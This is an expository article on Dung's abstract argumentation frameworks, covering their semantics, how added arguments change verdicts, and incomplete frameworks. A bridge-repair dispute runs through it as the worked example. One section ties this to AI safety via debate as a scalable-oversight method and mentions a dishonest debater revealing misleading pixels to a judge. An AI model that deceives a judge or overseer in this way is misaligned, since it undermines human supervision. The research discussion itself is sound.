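# Argument acceptance when only part of the argument graph is known

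## Argumentation frameworks, verdicts, and debates that show only part of the graph

Abstract argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence that studies which arguments a reasoner can accept when some of them conflict. It represents the arguments as a directed graph, called an argumentation framework, in which each node is an argument and an arrow from one node to another means that the first attacks the second. A rule called a semantics then picks out the sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced these graphs and the four semantics defined below. Researchers now apply the graphs to language models, as in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) and *Rashomon Memory* (2026). In *Rashomon Memory*, an AI agent's memory holds several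 perspectives that criticize one another, and the resulting graph determines whether the agent combines them, selects one or presents the disagreement.

Dung's rules apply to a graph that already contains every argument and every attack. In real disputes the graph is seldom complete, because evidence turns up late and people run out of time before they have made all their arguments. So it matters how far anyone can trust a verdict computed from only part of the graph. The same problem comes up in AI safety, where one proposal for supervising very capable systems has two of them argue before a judge, who hears only a small share of the arguments they could have made.

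### Attack, defence and four semantics

Dung starts from a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognize it ($i_1$). The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual ($a$). The first then calls the other government a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition ($i_2$). Arguments $i_1$ and $a$ attack each other, and $i_2$ attacks $a$, so the first speaker wins if the exchange stops there. Dung presents his theory as a formal account of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The verdict depends on the exchange stopping there, since the second speaker might have had an answer.

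An argumentation framework is a pair $AF = (AR, attacks)$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $attacks \subseteq AR \times AR$ is a set of ordered pairs. The definition leaves out the content of the arguments. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, credit this simplicity for the theory's use in areas as different as logic programming and game theory. They also warn against treating the theory as self-sufficient, because someone has to build the graph from a body of knowledge first and afterwards work out which conclusions the accepted arguments yield.

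Three definitions lead up to the semantics. Let $S$ be a set of arguments.

- $S$ is conflict-free if no member of $S$ attacks a member of $S$.
- $S$ defends an argument $A$ if, for every argument $B$ that attacks $A$, some member of $S$ attacks $B$.
- $S$ is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends each of its own members.

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold under questioning, because it contains an answer to every attack on it. The empty set always qualifies, trivially. Dung then collects everything that a set defends into a single function, the characteristic function:

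$$F(S) = \{A \in AR : S \text{ defends } A\}$$

The four semantics are different ways of choosing among the sets that survive these tests. The literature calls the chosen sets extensions.

- A complete extension is a conflict-free set with $F(S) = S$. It contains everything it defends and nothing else.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set with $F(S) = S$, and hence the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
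- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none. The simplest case is a single argument that attacks itself: it cannot join a conflict-free set, and nothing else is there to attack it.

Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. The grounded extension is cautious because it contains only the arguments that belong to every complete extension.

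As a running example, suppose a town council is arguing about an old bridge. The claim $c$ is that the town should repair it. Two objections attack $c$. The first, $b_1$, is that the steel is too corroded to repair, and the second, $b_2$, is that a new bridge would cost less. The reply $d_1$ attacks $b_1$ on the grounds that the latest inspection found rust only on the railings. The reply $d_2$ attacks $b_2$ on the grounds that the price quoted for a new bridge leaves out the demolition of the old one. The framework has five arguments and four attacks, $(b_1, c)$, $(b_2, c)$, $(d_1, b_1)$ and $(d_2, b_2)$.

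To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, one starts from the empty set and applies $F$ until nothing changes.

1. $F(\emptyset) = \{d_1, d_2\}$. The empty set contains no argument that could attack anything, so it defends only those arguments that nobody attacks.
2. $F(\{d_1, d_2\}) = \{c, d_1, d_2\}$. The attackers of $c$ are $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the set now contains an attacker of each.
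3. $F(\{c, d_1, d_2\}) = \{c, d_1, d_2\}$. The set does not grow, because $b_1$ could enter only if some member attacked $d_1$, and none does. The same goes for $b_2$ and $d_2$.

The grounded extension is $\{c, d_1, d_2\}$, and the verdict is to repair the bridge. On a finite graph without cycles, such as this one, the grounded extension is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension, so all four semantics give the same result.

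### Labels, and acceptance in some or all extensions

An extension identifies the accepted arguments but doesn't distinguish among the rest. It is often useful to separate rejected arguments from undecided ones, and Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, does this with three labels. An argument is *in* if and only if all its attackers are out, and *out* if and only if at least one of its attackers is in. Any other argument is *undecided*, which Caminada explains as abstaining from a position on it.

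In the bridge example, $d_1$ and $d_2$ have no attackers, so they are in by the first rule. That puts $b_1$ and $b_2$ out. These are the only attackers of $c$, so $c$ is in.

Labellings that obey the two rules correspond one to one with complete extensions. The in arguments form the extension, the arguments they attack are out, and the rest are undecided. The other semantics select among these labellings. The grounded labelling has the fewest in arguments and the most undecided ones. A preferred labelling has an in set that is as large as possible, and a stable labelling has no undecided arguments.

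A graph with cycles may have several extensions, so "accepted" needs a more precise definition. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to every extension. The two differ in a five-argument graph from *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, where $A$ attacks $B$, $B$ and $C$ attack each other, $D$ attacks $C$, and $D$ and $E$ attack each other.

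Nothing attacks $A$, so $A$ is in and $B$ is out. $C$ has two attackers, $B$ and $D$, so with $B$ out, its status depends on $D$. But $D$ and $E$ attack each other, and nothing else in the graph determines which of them to accept. Accepting $D$ puts $C$ and $E$ out and gives the extension $\{A, D\}$, while accepting $E$ gives $\{A, C, E\}$. Both sets are preferred and stable. $A$ is in both, so it is skeptically accepted. $C$, $D$ and $E$ are each in only one, so they are credulously but not skeptically accepted. $B$ is in neither. The grounded extension contains only $A$ and leaves $C$, $D$ and $E$ undecided.

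Under the grounded semantics, credulous and skeptical acceptance are always the same because there is only one extension. Under the stable semantics, a framework may have no extension, and then every argument in it counts as skeptically accepted because no extension leaves it out. In *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues find this counterintuitive and also study a stricter version of skeptical acceptance that requires at least one extension.

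### Two AI systems and a judge

People can train an AI system by grading what it does, as long as they can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses cases where people cannot. A second system might point out flaws that the human grader would miss, but its criticisms may also be hard to assess and may have flaws of their own, as may any replies to them. The paper proposes letting the two systems continue this exchange until it reaches something that a person can judge.

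In the basic game, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system wins. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can. Irving and colleagues say the scheme's usefulness depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Eight years later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of using AI systems to help people supervise those same systems accurately.

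The transcript is short by design. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a user should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, or that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport. They follow a single line of argument, and a system that switches to a different line concedes defeat. The full reason for the right answer is a tree containing every relevant point and counterpoint, and the debate is one path through it.

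If each statement allowed ten sensible replies, a debate of six statements could run in a million different ways, and the judge would see one of them. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can still be good evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it. They compare debate to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game. The correct first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but one game between strong players gives some evidence of what that move is. A path that weak or careless debaters chose would give much less evidence about the branches they skipped.

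Experiments and formal models have restricted the judge's view just as tightly. In a first test by Irving and colleagues, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels the debaters revealed. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but a dishonest one could pick misleading pixels. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models a class of debates in which the debaters may state only elementary features of the world, and it considers judges who can take in a limited amount of information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, two copies of one language model debated in natural language for three turns each, with instructions to stay within 100 words a turn. A human judge with no expertise in a technical topic such as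 mirror life would therefore read at most 600 words of debate about it.

Baumeister and colleagues note that even the arguments people make in dialogue are mostly enthymemes, which state only some of their premises and leave the listener to supply the rest from common knowledge. Listeners with different background knowledge may therefore reconstruct different arguments, and different attacks between those arguments, from the same words.

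Neither Irving and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues describe debate in Dung's terms, so treating a transcript as part of an argumentation framework is an interpretation, not an established result. On this reading, the revealed part of the graph is the arguments that the debaters state before the judge rules, and the unexplored part is those that exist or could be made but are not stated. The bridge dispute could be such a transcript. One system states $c$, the other answers with $b_1$ and $b_2$ in a single turn, and the first replies with $d_1$ and $d_2$. Those five arguments are the revealed part, and the transcript does not show what else bears on the bridge.

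Evaluating a game tree and labelling a tree of attacks are nearly the same computation, because a move in a game like Go wins if every reply to it loses, and an argument is in if every attacker is out. Debates fit Dung's graphs less well in other respects. A debater may support an earlier point without attacking anything, and Dung's graphs have no arrow for support. A human judge also doesn't have to follow the labels.

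### Undecided, unknown and unstated

There are three reasons a judge can be unable to say whether to accept an argument, and more investigation helps with only two of them.

An argument can be undecided even when the whole graph is known. In Caminada's example, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is unreliable, and Elmo says that Bert is unreliable, so each statement attacks the next in a cycle. Suppose Bert's statement is in. Then its attacker, Elmo's statement, is out, so Ernie's must be in. But that requires Bert's to be out, which is a contradiction. Supposing that Bert's statement is out leads to a contradiction in the same way. All three statements are therefore undecided under every complete labelling. A judge who searched the graph more carefully would reach the same verdict, because every argument and attack is already known.

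A label may instead be unknown because the graph is incomplete. Suppose the council knows that the quoted price for the new bridge might leave out demolition, but nobody has checked the contract. Until someone does, it is uncertain whether $d_2$ exists. If it does, $c$ is in, as before. If it does not, nothing attacks $b_2$, so $b_2$ is in and $c$ is out. The claim $c$ is not undecided in either of these two possible graphs, which are called completions. It has no label in the incomplete framework itself, because labels are defined only for completions.

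The third case is an argument that nobody has yet stated. After Bob answers "Bali" but before Alice raises the passport problem, the judge may think Bali is obviously right because the passport has not come to mind. After Alice raises it, the judge may switch to Alaska, unaware that expedited service exists. Labelling the transcript would not reveal the missing argument at either point. If "Bali is better" attacks Alaska, the passport problem attacks Bali, and expedited service attacks the passport problem, then every stated argument is either in or out at each stage, and none is undecided or marked as uncertain.

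An unstated argument is therefore harder to allow for than an uncertain one. The council can put $d_2$ on a list of things to check because someone has already thought of it and knows what it would attack, but it can't list the expedited passport service until somebody mentions it. An incomplete framework represents doubt only about arguments and attacks that its author has named. To use one to reason about the unexplored part of a debate, the author must first guess what that part might contain.

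## How adding one argument changes a verdict

In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds another premise. This property is called monotonicity. Argumentation frameworks are nonmonotonic, because adding arguments and attacks can cause a previously accepted argument to no longer be accepted.

The effect is most extreme in a chain. Let $a_0$ be a claim, and let each later argument attack the one before it:

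$$a_n \rightarrow a_{n-1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow a_1 \rightarrow a_0$$

In a chain where $a_0$ is the claim and each later argument attacks the one before it, nothing attacks the last argument, $a_n$, so it is in. That puts $a_{n-1}$ out, so $a_{n-2}$ is in because its only attacker is out. In general, $a_i$ is in exactly when $n-i$ is even, so $a_0$ is in exactly when $n$ is even. Adding $a_{n+1}$ reverses every label already in the chain, however long the chain is. If two people take turns extending it, one defending $a_0$ and the other attacking it, the label of $a_0$ always matches the position of whoever spoke last and gives no other information.

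The bridge dispute branches, so a new argument reverses only some of the labels. Suppose an opponent of the repair argues ($e$) that the inspector looked only at what he could see from the road. This attacks $d_1$, the reply that the inspection found rust only on the railings. Nothing attacks $e$, so $e$ is in and $d_1$ is out. Since $d_1$ was the only attacker of the corrosion objection $b_1$, $b_1$ is now in, so $c$ is out. A supporter of the repair then argues ($f$) that the inspector's report contains photographs of the underside. This attacks $e$, and the original arguments return to their earlier labels.

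| Arguments stated | $c$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $e$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original five | in | out | out | in | in | | |
| with $e$ | out | in | out | out | in | in | |
| with $e$ and $f$ | in | out | out | in | in | out | in |

The argument $e$, about an inspector's vantage point, is three attacks away from the claim, but adding it reverses the verdict. This is because $c$ is accepted only if both objections are answered, so the opponent needs to revive only one. The labels depend only on the current graph, so a judge who hears both $e$ and $f$ reaches the same verdict as a judge who hears neither, while a judge who hears $e$ but not $f$ reaches the opposite verdict.

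### Which way the new attacks point

In *Expanding Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumann and Brewka (2010) studied how adding finitely many arguments to a framework affects its extensions. They call the larger framework an expansion of the original and distinguish three kinds of expansion.

- In a normal expansion, every new attack involves at least one new argument. The attacks among the old arguments stay exactly as they were.
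- A strong expansion is a normal expansion in which no old argument attacks a new one.
- A weak expansion is a normal expansion in which no new argument attacks an old one.

Doutre and Mailly (2018), in the survey *Constraints and changes*, compare normal expansion to a classical debate, where people can add to what has been said but can't change it. Adding $e$ to the bridge dispute is a strong expansion, and so is adding $f$ afterwards. An example of a weak expansion is to add the argument $h$, that the town should close the crossing for good, and have $c$ attack it. Then $h$ is out and nothing else changes.

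Weak expansions are the ones that preserve verdicts. In a weak expansion an old argument has the same attackers as before, and those attackers have the same attackers as before. So whether a set defends an old argument depends only on the old members of that set. If $A$ is the set of old arguments, $F$ the old characteristic function and $F'$ the new one, then for every set $S$

$$F'(S) \cap A = F(S \cap A)$$

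The grounded extension comes from applying the function repeatedly to the empty set, so by induction the old arguments in it never change. Each old complete extension is the set of old arguments in some new complete extension, and the old arguments in each new complete extension form an old one. The same holds for preferred extensions. Old arguments that were credulously or skeptically accepted therefore remain so, and the number of extensions cannot fall. It can rise, for instance when two new arguments attack each other and each produces its own extension.

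Stable semantics is the exception. Adding an argument that attacks itself and has no other attacker leaves the whole framework without a stable extension, even if the new argument attacks none of the old ones.

The guarantee has limited use because people in a dispute mostly add arguments to attack existing ones, and a weak expansion excludes those additions. The guarantee covers consequences and side issues, such as what the town should do if the claim fails.

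### Seven things that can happen to the extensions

*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) works out the possible effects of adding a single argument that attacks old ones. It compares the extensions before and after the change and names each outcome. It also examines whether the change is monotone, meaning that every old extension lies inside some new one.

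| Change | What happens to the extensions | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|
| conservative | they stay exactly the same | always |
| expansive | their number stays the same and each new one strictly contains an old one | always |
| decisive | there were none, several, or only the empty one, and now there is exactly one, which is not empty | sometimes |
| questioning | there are more than before, and at least two | sometimes |
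| restrictive | there are fewer than before, but at least two | never |
| altering | their number stays the same, but some old one lies inside no new one | never |
| destructive | there was a non-empty one, and now there is none or only the empty one | never |

Adding $e$ to the bridge dispute is an altering change, because it replaces the single extension $\{c, d_1, d_2\}$ with $\{b_1, d_2, e\}$. Adding $f$ is also an altering change. In the cycle of Bert, Ernie and Elmo, all three statements are undecided. If a fourth person adds an unanswered argument against Bert's statement, the change is decisive, because Bert's statement becomes out, Ernie's becomes in and Elmo's becomes out.

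Under the grounded semantics, a change is never questioning or restrictive, because there is always exactly one extension. Cayrol and colleagues show that a change is destructive exactly when the new argument attacks every previously unattacked argument and is itself attacked. In the bridge dispute, if a new argument attacks both $d_1$ and $d_2$ and is attacked by $b_1$, every argument has an attacker. The grounded extension is then empty, which leaves every argument undecided.

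A new argument with no attackers belongs to every extension under the grounded and preferred semantics. The latest argument in a debate usually has no attackers yet, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it would still be accepted after someone replied to it.

### When a new argument cannot reach the claim

Most additions to a large graph leave most of it unchanged. The simplest way to test whether a new argument can affect an existing one is to look for a path of attacks from the new argument to the existing one. Without such a path, the existing argument keeps its status under the grounded, complete and preferred semantics, for the same reason that weak expansions don't change existing verdicts. The survey by Doutre and Mailly describes an earlier method that splits a framework into affected and unaffected parts on this basis.

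It also matters whether the number of attacks on the path is odd or even. Cayrol and colleagues say that one argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. They prove that under the grounded semantics an accepted argument stays accepted unless the new one indirectly attacks it. The path from $e$ to $c$ runs through $d_1$ and $b_1$ and has three attacks, so adding $e$ could make $c$ lose its acceptance, and it does. A second attacker of $b_1$ would be two attacks away from $c$, so adding it could not have this effect. An odd path only makes the loss possible, since another argument may block the effect.

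Alfano, Greco and Parisi (2017), in *Efficient Computation of Extensions for Dynamic Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, use the labels of two arguments to list cases in which an extension survives a new attack between them. If the target is already out, the extension survives under the complete, preferred, stable and grounded semantics. If the target is in and the attacker is out, it survives under the first three, but not always under the grounded. The bridge dispute shows why the grounded semantics differs. Suppose the council notices that $b_1$ also attacks $d_1$, because an inspection of that kind would not reveal corrosion that deep. Before this, $b_1$ was out only because $d_1$ attacked it. The set $\{c, d_1, d_2\}$ is still preferred and stable, since $d_1$ attacks $b_1$ in return, but the grounded extension shrinks to $\{d_2\}$ and $c$ becomes undecided.

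A new argument can also change a verdict that depends on all the extensions, even when an existing extension survives. Cayrol and colleagues note that new preferred extensions may appear beside the old ones. For example, let $A$ and $C$ attack each other, let $A$ attack $B$, and let $B$ attack $C$. The only preferred extension is $\{A\}$, because $C$ has no defence against $B$. Now add $Z$, which attacks $B$. Since $B$ was already rejected, $A$ remains in a preferred extension, $\{A, Z\}$. But $Z$ also defends $C$ against $B$, so $\{C, Z\}$ is preferred as well, and $A$ is no longer skeptically accepted.

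$B$ was out because of $A$, but $A$'s status depended on $B$'s attack on $C$. $Z$ would have made no difference to the rest of the graph if $B$ had been out for an independent reason, meaning an attacker that belongs to every extension and that no path of attacks from $B$ can reach. Such an attacker keeps its status whatever happens to $B$, so $B$ stays out.

### Recomputing only what may have changed

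Alfano and colleagues built a three-step algorithm on these conditions. It takes a framework, one of its extensions and a new attack, and returns an extension of the updated framework. Adding an argument reduces to this case, because one can first add the argument with no attacks and then add its attacks.

1. Find the influenced set. Start from the target of the new attack and follow the attacks forward. Stop at any argument that has an accepted attacker which no path from the target reaches, because its label cannot change. If the labels already show that the extension survives, the set is empty and the work is finished.
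2. Cut out the part of the graph that contains the influenced arguments, and attach what the rest of the graph contributes. An accepted attacker outside the part comes along with its attack. An undecided attacker outside becomes a self-attack on its target, which stops the target from being accepted. Attackers that are out contribute nothing.
3. Run any existing solver on this small graph and merge the result with the untouched part of the old extension.

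In the bridge dispute, we first add $e$ without any attacks, so the extension becomes $\{c, d_1, d_2, e\}$. We then add the attack from $e$ on $d_1$, which makes the influenced set $\{d_1, b_1, c\}$. The small graph omits $b_2$ because it is out, leaving the chain $e \rightarrow d_1 \rightarrow b_1 \rightarrow c$, whose extension is $\{e, b_1\}$. The union of this with $\{d_2, e\}$, the part of the old extension outside the influenced set, is $\{b_1, d_2, e\}$, which matches the table of labels above.

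Suppose instead that the corrosion objection already had a second reply, $d_3$, that an X-ray of the girders found sound steel. The forward search from $d_1$ would then stop at $b_1$, because $d_3$ keeps $b_1$ out regardless of $d_1$. The influenced set would contain only $d_1$, and $c$ would stay in. A second reply can therefore protect a verdict against a later argument even if it has no effect on the current verdict.

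In experiments, the method was on average two orders of magnitude faster than computing an extension from scratch with the solver that won the 2015 international competition for the semantics being tested. *An Incremental Algorithm for Computing the Grounded Extension of Dynamic Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and Parisi, 2019) describes a later version for the grounded semantics, which was also faster on average than the competition-winning solver CoQuiAAS.

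These are averages over test graphs, and a new attack near the top of a densely connected graph could still affect nearly every argument. Under the stable semantics, the small graph may have no extension even though the whole graph has one, and then the algorithm has to start over. The 2017 method also returns only one extension, which is enough to decide acceptance under the grounded semantics but can only establish credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics.

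### From accepted to rejected

An opponent of $c$ may want it labelled out, with an accepted argument attacking it, rather than just removed from the extension. In *From Acceptance to Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, Heine and Ulbricht (2024) asked when expanding the framework can achieve this. They count a set $Z$ as rejected if some labelling's out arguments are exactly the members of $Z$.

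Under the grounded, complete and preferred semantics, for any framework and any set $Z$, some strong expansion rejects exactly $Z$. In the bridge dispute, we can reject only $c$ by adding an argument $x$ that attacks $c$ and a self-attacking argument $y$ that attacks $d_1$ and $d_2$. Then $x$ is in and $c$ is out. Since $y$ can be neither in nor out, $d_1$ and $d_2$ become undecided, and so do $b_1$ and $b_2$. We need $y$ only to keep other arguments from being out, so adding $x$ alone is enough if it doesn't matter what else is rejected along with $c$.

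Stable labellings have no undecided arguments, so the arguments outside $Z$ must all be labelled in. Heine and Ulbricht show that a normal or strong expansion can reject $Z$ under the stable semantics exactly when those arguments do not attack one another. An expansion therefore cannot reject only $c$, because $d_1$ attacks $b_1$, but it can reject $c$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together. The same condition applies to what they call a local expansion, which adds attacks between existing arguments but no new arguments.

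They then also require that everything acceptable before remain acceptable, which they call consensus preservation. Their example is a four-person debate about climate change. Dagobert wants climate change stopped, Bob calls it natural, Anna would rather adapt to it, and Carol says prevention is better than dealing with the consequences. Anna and Carol attack each other, Anna attacks Bob, and Bob attacks Dagobert, so the two stable positions are Anna with Dagobert and Bob with Carol.

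Adding one argument that attacks only Bob's is enough to give a stable labelling that rejects exactly Anna and Bob, because Carol already attacks Anna. But this removes the position that Bob shared with Carol. To keep both old positions, Anna's and Bob's arguments must each attack the new argument. That takes four changes instead of two, and Anna and Bob are then both rejected in only one of the three stable labellings.

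Under the complete, preferred and stable semantics, a normal expansion can preserve consensus whenever it can reject the set. Under the grounded semantics, it can preserve consensus only if the set was already rejected, because there is just one extension to preserve. Heine and Ulbricht also consider a stricter kind of rejection, in which the arguments are out in every labelling. If any of those arguments was credulously accepted before, no expansion can achieve this while preserving the old extensions, because at least one of those extensions contains that argument.

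### Arguments that bring others with them

All these constructions assume that someone can add a suitable argument wherever one is needed in the graph. Heine and Ulbricht acknowledge that this depends on whether the speaker can back the argument up. Prakken (2023) had already made this point as a general objection in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics*, directed at a theorem by Baumann and Brewka on enforcement, the search for additions that get chosen arguments accepted. They prove the theorem by adding a single argument that attacks everything outside the chosen set.

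Prakken examines this step in ASPIC+, a formal system in which an argument is a series of inferences from premises. Each inference applies either a strict rule, which has no exceptions, or a defeasible rule, which allows them. Prakken calls an attack a defeat if it succeeds given the relative strength of the two arguments. An argument's intermediate steps are also arguments, called its subarguments, and whatever defeats a subargument also defeats every argument built on it. To keep track of what anyone could say, he fixes a background framework of all available arguments and allows an expansion only if it draws on that framework and includes everything that follows from what it adds.

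Some of the additions in the abstract proofs are then impossible. An argument that uses only strict rules and unquestionable premises has no possible attacker. In other cases an attacker exists but also attacks another argument. Suppose that $b_1$ and $d_2$ both rely on one engineer's survey, which describes the corrosion and lists the cost of demolition. A supporter of the repair who can answer $b_1$ only by discrediting the survey also loses $d_2$. Losing $d_2$ reinstates $b_2$, so $c$ is out. Dung called arguments of this sort controversial, because they both defend a claim and indirectly attack it.

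New premises can also support arguments the speaker didn't intend. The supporter who added $f$ relied on the photographs in the inspector's report. If one of them shows a cracked pier, anyone can now make a new argument, $g$, that the pier is cracked and the bridge is beyond repair. With $e$ but not $f$, $c$ was out, and $f$ was meant to bring it back in. Adding $f$ does put $e$ out and $d_1$ in, but $g$ attacks $c$ directly. In the abstract graph $f$ could be added alone, whereas here the photographs that support $f$ also support $g$.

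The objection affects some results in this section more than others. An allowed expansion in Prakken's sense is still an expansion, so theorems about what an addition cannot do still hold, provided that one checks their conditions against everything that comes with the addition. The objection is a problem for theorems which say that some helpful or harmful addition exists, including Heine and Ulbricht's existence results and the theorem Prakken discusses.

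He proves replacements that include the missing conditions. For instance, an expansion can bring a conflict-free set of unaccepted arguments into every grounded, complete and preferred extension if some new arguments defeat all the set's defeaters and nothing in the expanded framework, including whatever the new arguments imply, defeats those new arguments. He also gives an exact condition for a single argument, assuming that the background framework contains, for any statement, a strict rule asserting it outright. Some allowed expansion can then make the argument skeptically accepted if and only if every existing defeater of the argument can be defeated without also defeating the argument itself.

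How much the objection matters depends on the setting. In medical diagnosis or a criminal investigation, the general knowledge is fixed and only certain facts could still emerge, so many abstractly possible arguments will never be available. Prakken observes that people can often say and challenge anything in natural-language debate, and for such cases he lets the background framework contain every rule and premise that anyone could use. The abstract theorems are more accurate there, although a new premise can still support an unwelcome conclusion.

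Internal structure also complicates the test for whether a new argument can reach the claim. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (Liao, 2026) records direct attacks and subargument links separately. It shows that such a framework can be translated into an ordinary attack graph with the same extensions by treating every attack on a subargument as an attack on all the arguments built on it. But the translation discards the subargument links, so the resulting graph no longer shows which arguments fail when a new attack defeats one of their subarguments.

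Suppose the bridge graph includes, as $r$, the part of $d_1$ that argues the inspection report is reliable. A new argument against $r$ also defeats $d_1$, and $c$ goes out just as it did after $e$, even though $r$ itself attacks nothing and so no path of attacks leads from $r$ to $c$. To know whether an addition can matter, a judge has to work out every attack it brings before looking for a path. *On the incremental computation of semantics in dynamic argumentation* (Alfano et al., 2021) treats recomputation for abstract frameworks and for knowledge bases of defeasible rules as separate problems, and in the second the update changes the material from which people build arguments.

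## Incomplete frameworks, and possible versus necessary acceptance

People in a dispute can often name arguments that might still come up without knowing which ones will. An incomplete argumentation framework puts all the arguments in one graph and marks the uncertain ones. One can then ask which verdicts hold in at least one of the graphs that could result, and which hold in all of them.

### Four parts and their completions

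Baumeister and colleagues define an incomplete framework as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{A}^?, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{R}^? \rangle$ with these parts:

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of certain arguments.
- $\mathcal{A}^?$ is the set of uncertain arguments, which may or may not exist.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of certain attacks.
- $\mathcal{R}^?$ is the set of uncertain attacks.

No argument is both certain and uncertain, and the same goes for attacks. An attack of either kind may connect any two arguments. A completion is an ordinary framework $\langle \mathcal{A}^*, \mathcal{R}^* \rangle$ that results from deciding, for each uncertain element, whether it is present:

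$$\mathcal{A} \subseteq \mathcal{A}^* \subseteq \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{A}^?, \qquad \mathcal{R}|_{\mathcal{A}^*} \subseteq \mathcal{R}^* \subseteq (\mathcal{R} \cup \mathcal{R}^?)|_{\mathcal{A}^*}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}|_{\mathcal{A}^*}$ means the attacks in $\mathcal{R}$ that have both ends in $\mathcal{A}^*$, so a certain attack is present exactly when both of its ends are. For example, nobody on the council doubts that photographs of the bridge's underside would answer the complaint that the inspector stayed on the road, but if nobody makes the complaint, that attack is absent. An uncertain attack may be missing even when both of its ends are present.

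Baumeister and colleagues describe how each kind of doubt can arise in ASPIC+, the system of premises and inference rules that Prakken uses. If it is unclear whether a rule holds, any argument that applies the rule is uncertain. An attack can be uncertain because the relative strength of the arguments is unclear. Suppose two arguments reach contradictory conclusions, and the second is known to be at least as strong as the first. The first argument's attack succeeds if the two are equally strong and fails if the second is strictly stronger, so the attack is uncertain when it isn't known which is the case.

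In the earliest version of the idea, only attacks could be uncertain. Mailly, in *Extension-based Semantics for Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, traces it to work on merging the frameworks of several agents. Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2007) used partial frameworks for this, in which every ordered pair of arguments is an attack, a non-attack or unknown. Baumeister, Rothe and colleagues introduced uncertain arguments in 2015, and by 2018 Baumeister, Neugebauer, Rothe and their co-authors had combined uncertain arguments with uncertain attacks. Merging is still one of the uses they have in mind. They pool all the agents' arguments and attacks, count an element as certain if it occurs in every agent's framework, and count the rest as uncertain.

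### The eight completions of the bridge dispute

In this example, the five original arguments about the bridge are certain, and three others are uncertain. Two of the uncertain arguments appeared earlier. The complaint about the inspector's vantage point, $e$, attacks $d_1$, and the reply about his photographs, $f$, attacks $e$. The third is a new argument, that steel prices have risen since the contractor quoted for a new bridge. It reuses the letter $g$, which previously stood for the cracked pier, and attacks $b_2$, the objection that a new bridge would cost less. All the attacks are certain, so the three uncertain arguments give $2^3 = 8$ completions.

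| Uncertain arguments present | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| none | $c, d_1, d_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ |
| $f$ | $c, d_1, d_2, f$ | $b_1, b_2$ |
| $g$ | $c, d_1, d_2, g$ | $b_1, b_2$ |
| $f, g$ | $c, d_1, d_2, f, g$ | $b_1, b_2$ |
| $e$ | $b_1, d_2, e$ | $c, b_2, d_1$ |
| $e, g$ | $b_1, d_2, e, g$ | $c, b_2, d_1$ |
| $e, f$ | $c, d_1, d_2, f$ | $b_1, b_2, e$ |
| $e, f, g$ | $c, d_1, d_2, f, g$ | $b_1, b_2, e$ |

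The claim $c$ is out only in the two completions where $e$ is present and $f$ is absent. In the other six, it is in. So $c$ is possibly accepted, meaning accepted in at least one completion, but not necessarily accepted, which would require acceptance in all eight. The argument $b_2$ is rejected in every completion because $d_2$ always attacks it and nothing attacks $d_2$, which is why $g$ never affects the claim.

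Suppose next that the photographs may be too blurred to show anything, so that the attack from $f$ to $e$ is also uncertain. The framework then has four uncertain elements but only ten completions, rather than 16, because this attack is possible only in completions that contain both $e$ and $f$. Mailly (2020), in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, gives $2^n$ as an upper bound for $n$ uncertain elements and notes that a framework may have fewer completions for this reason.

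### Why six out of eight is not a probability

An incomplete framework contains no information about likelihood, so the table does not show that $c$ has a 75 per cent chance of acceptance. That figure would follow if $e$ and $f$ were independent and each as likely to be present as absent.

The count also depends on how many arguments someone uses to express the same doubt. Suppose the council's clerk records the complaint about the inspector as two uncertain arguments, one that he stayed on the road and one that he never went beneath the deck, and $f$ attacks both. There are now 16 completions, and in ten of them $c$ is in. The share has dropped from three quarters to five eighths, although nobody has learned anything new about the bridge.

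A probabilistic argumentation framework supplies the missing numbers by giving each argument and each attack a probability of existing. If $e$ and $f$ exist independently with probabilities $p_e$ and $p_f$, then

$$P(c \text{ is accepted}) = 1 - p_e(1 - p_f)$$

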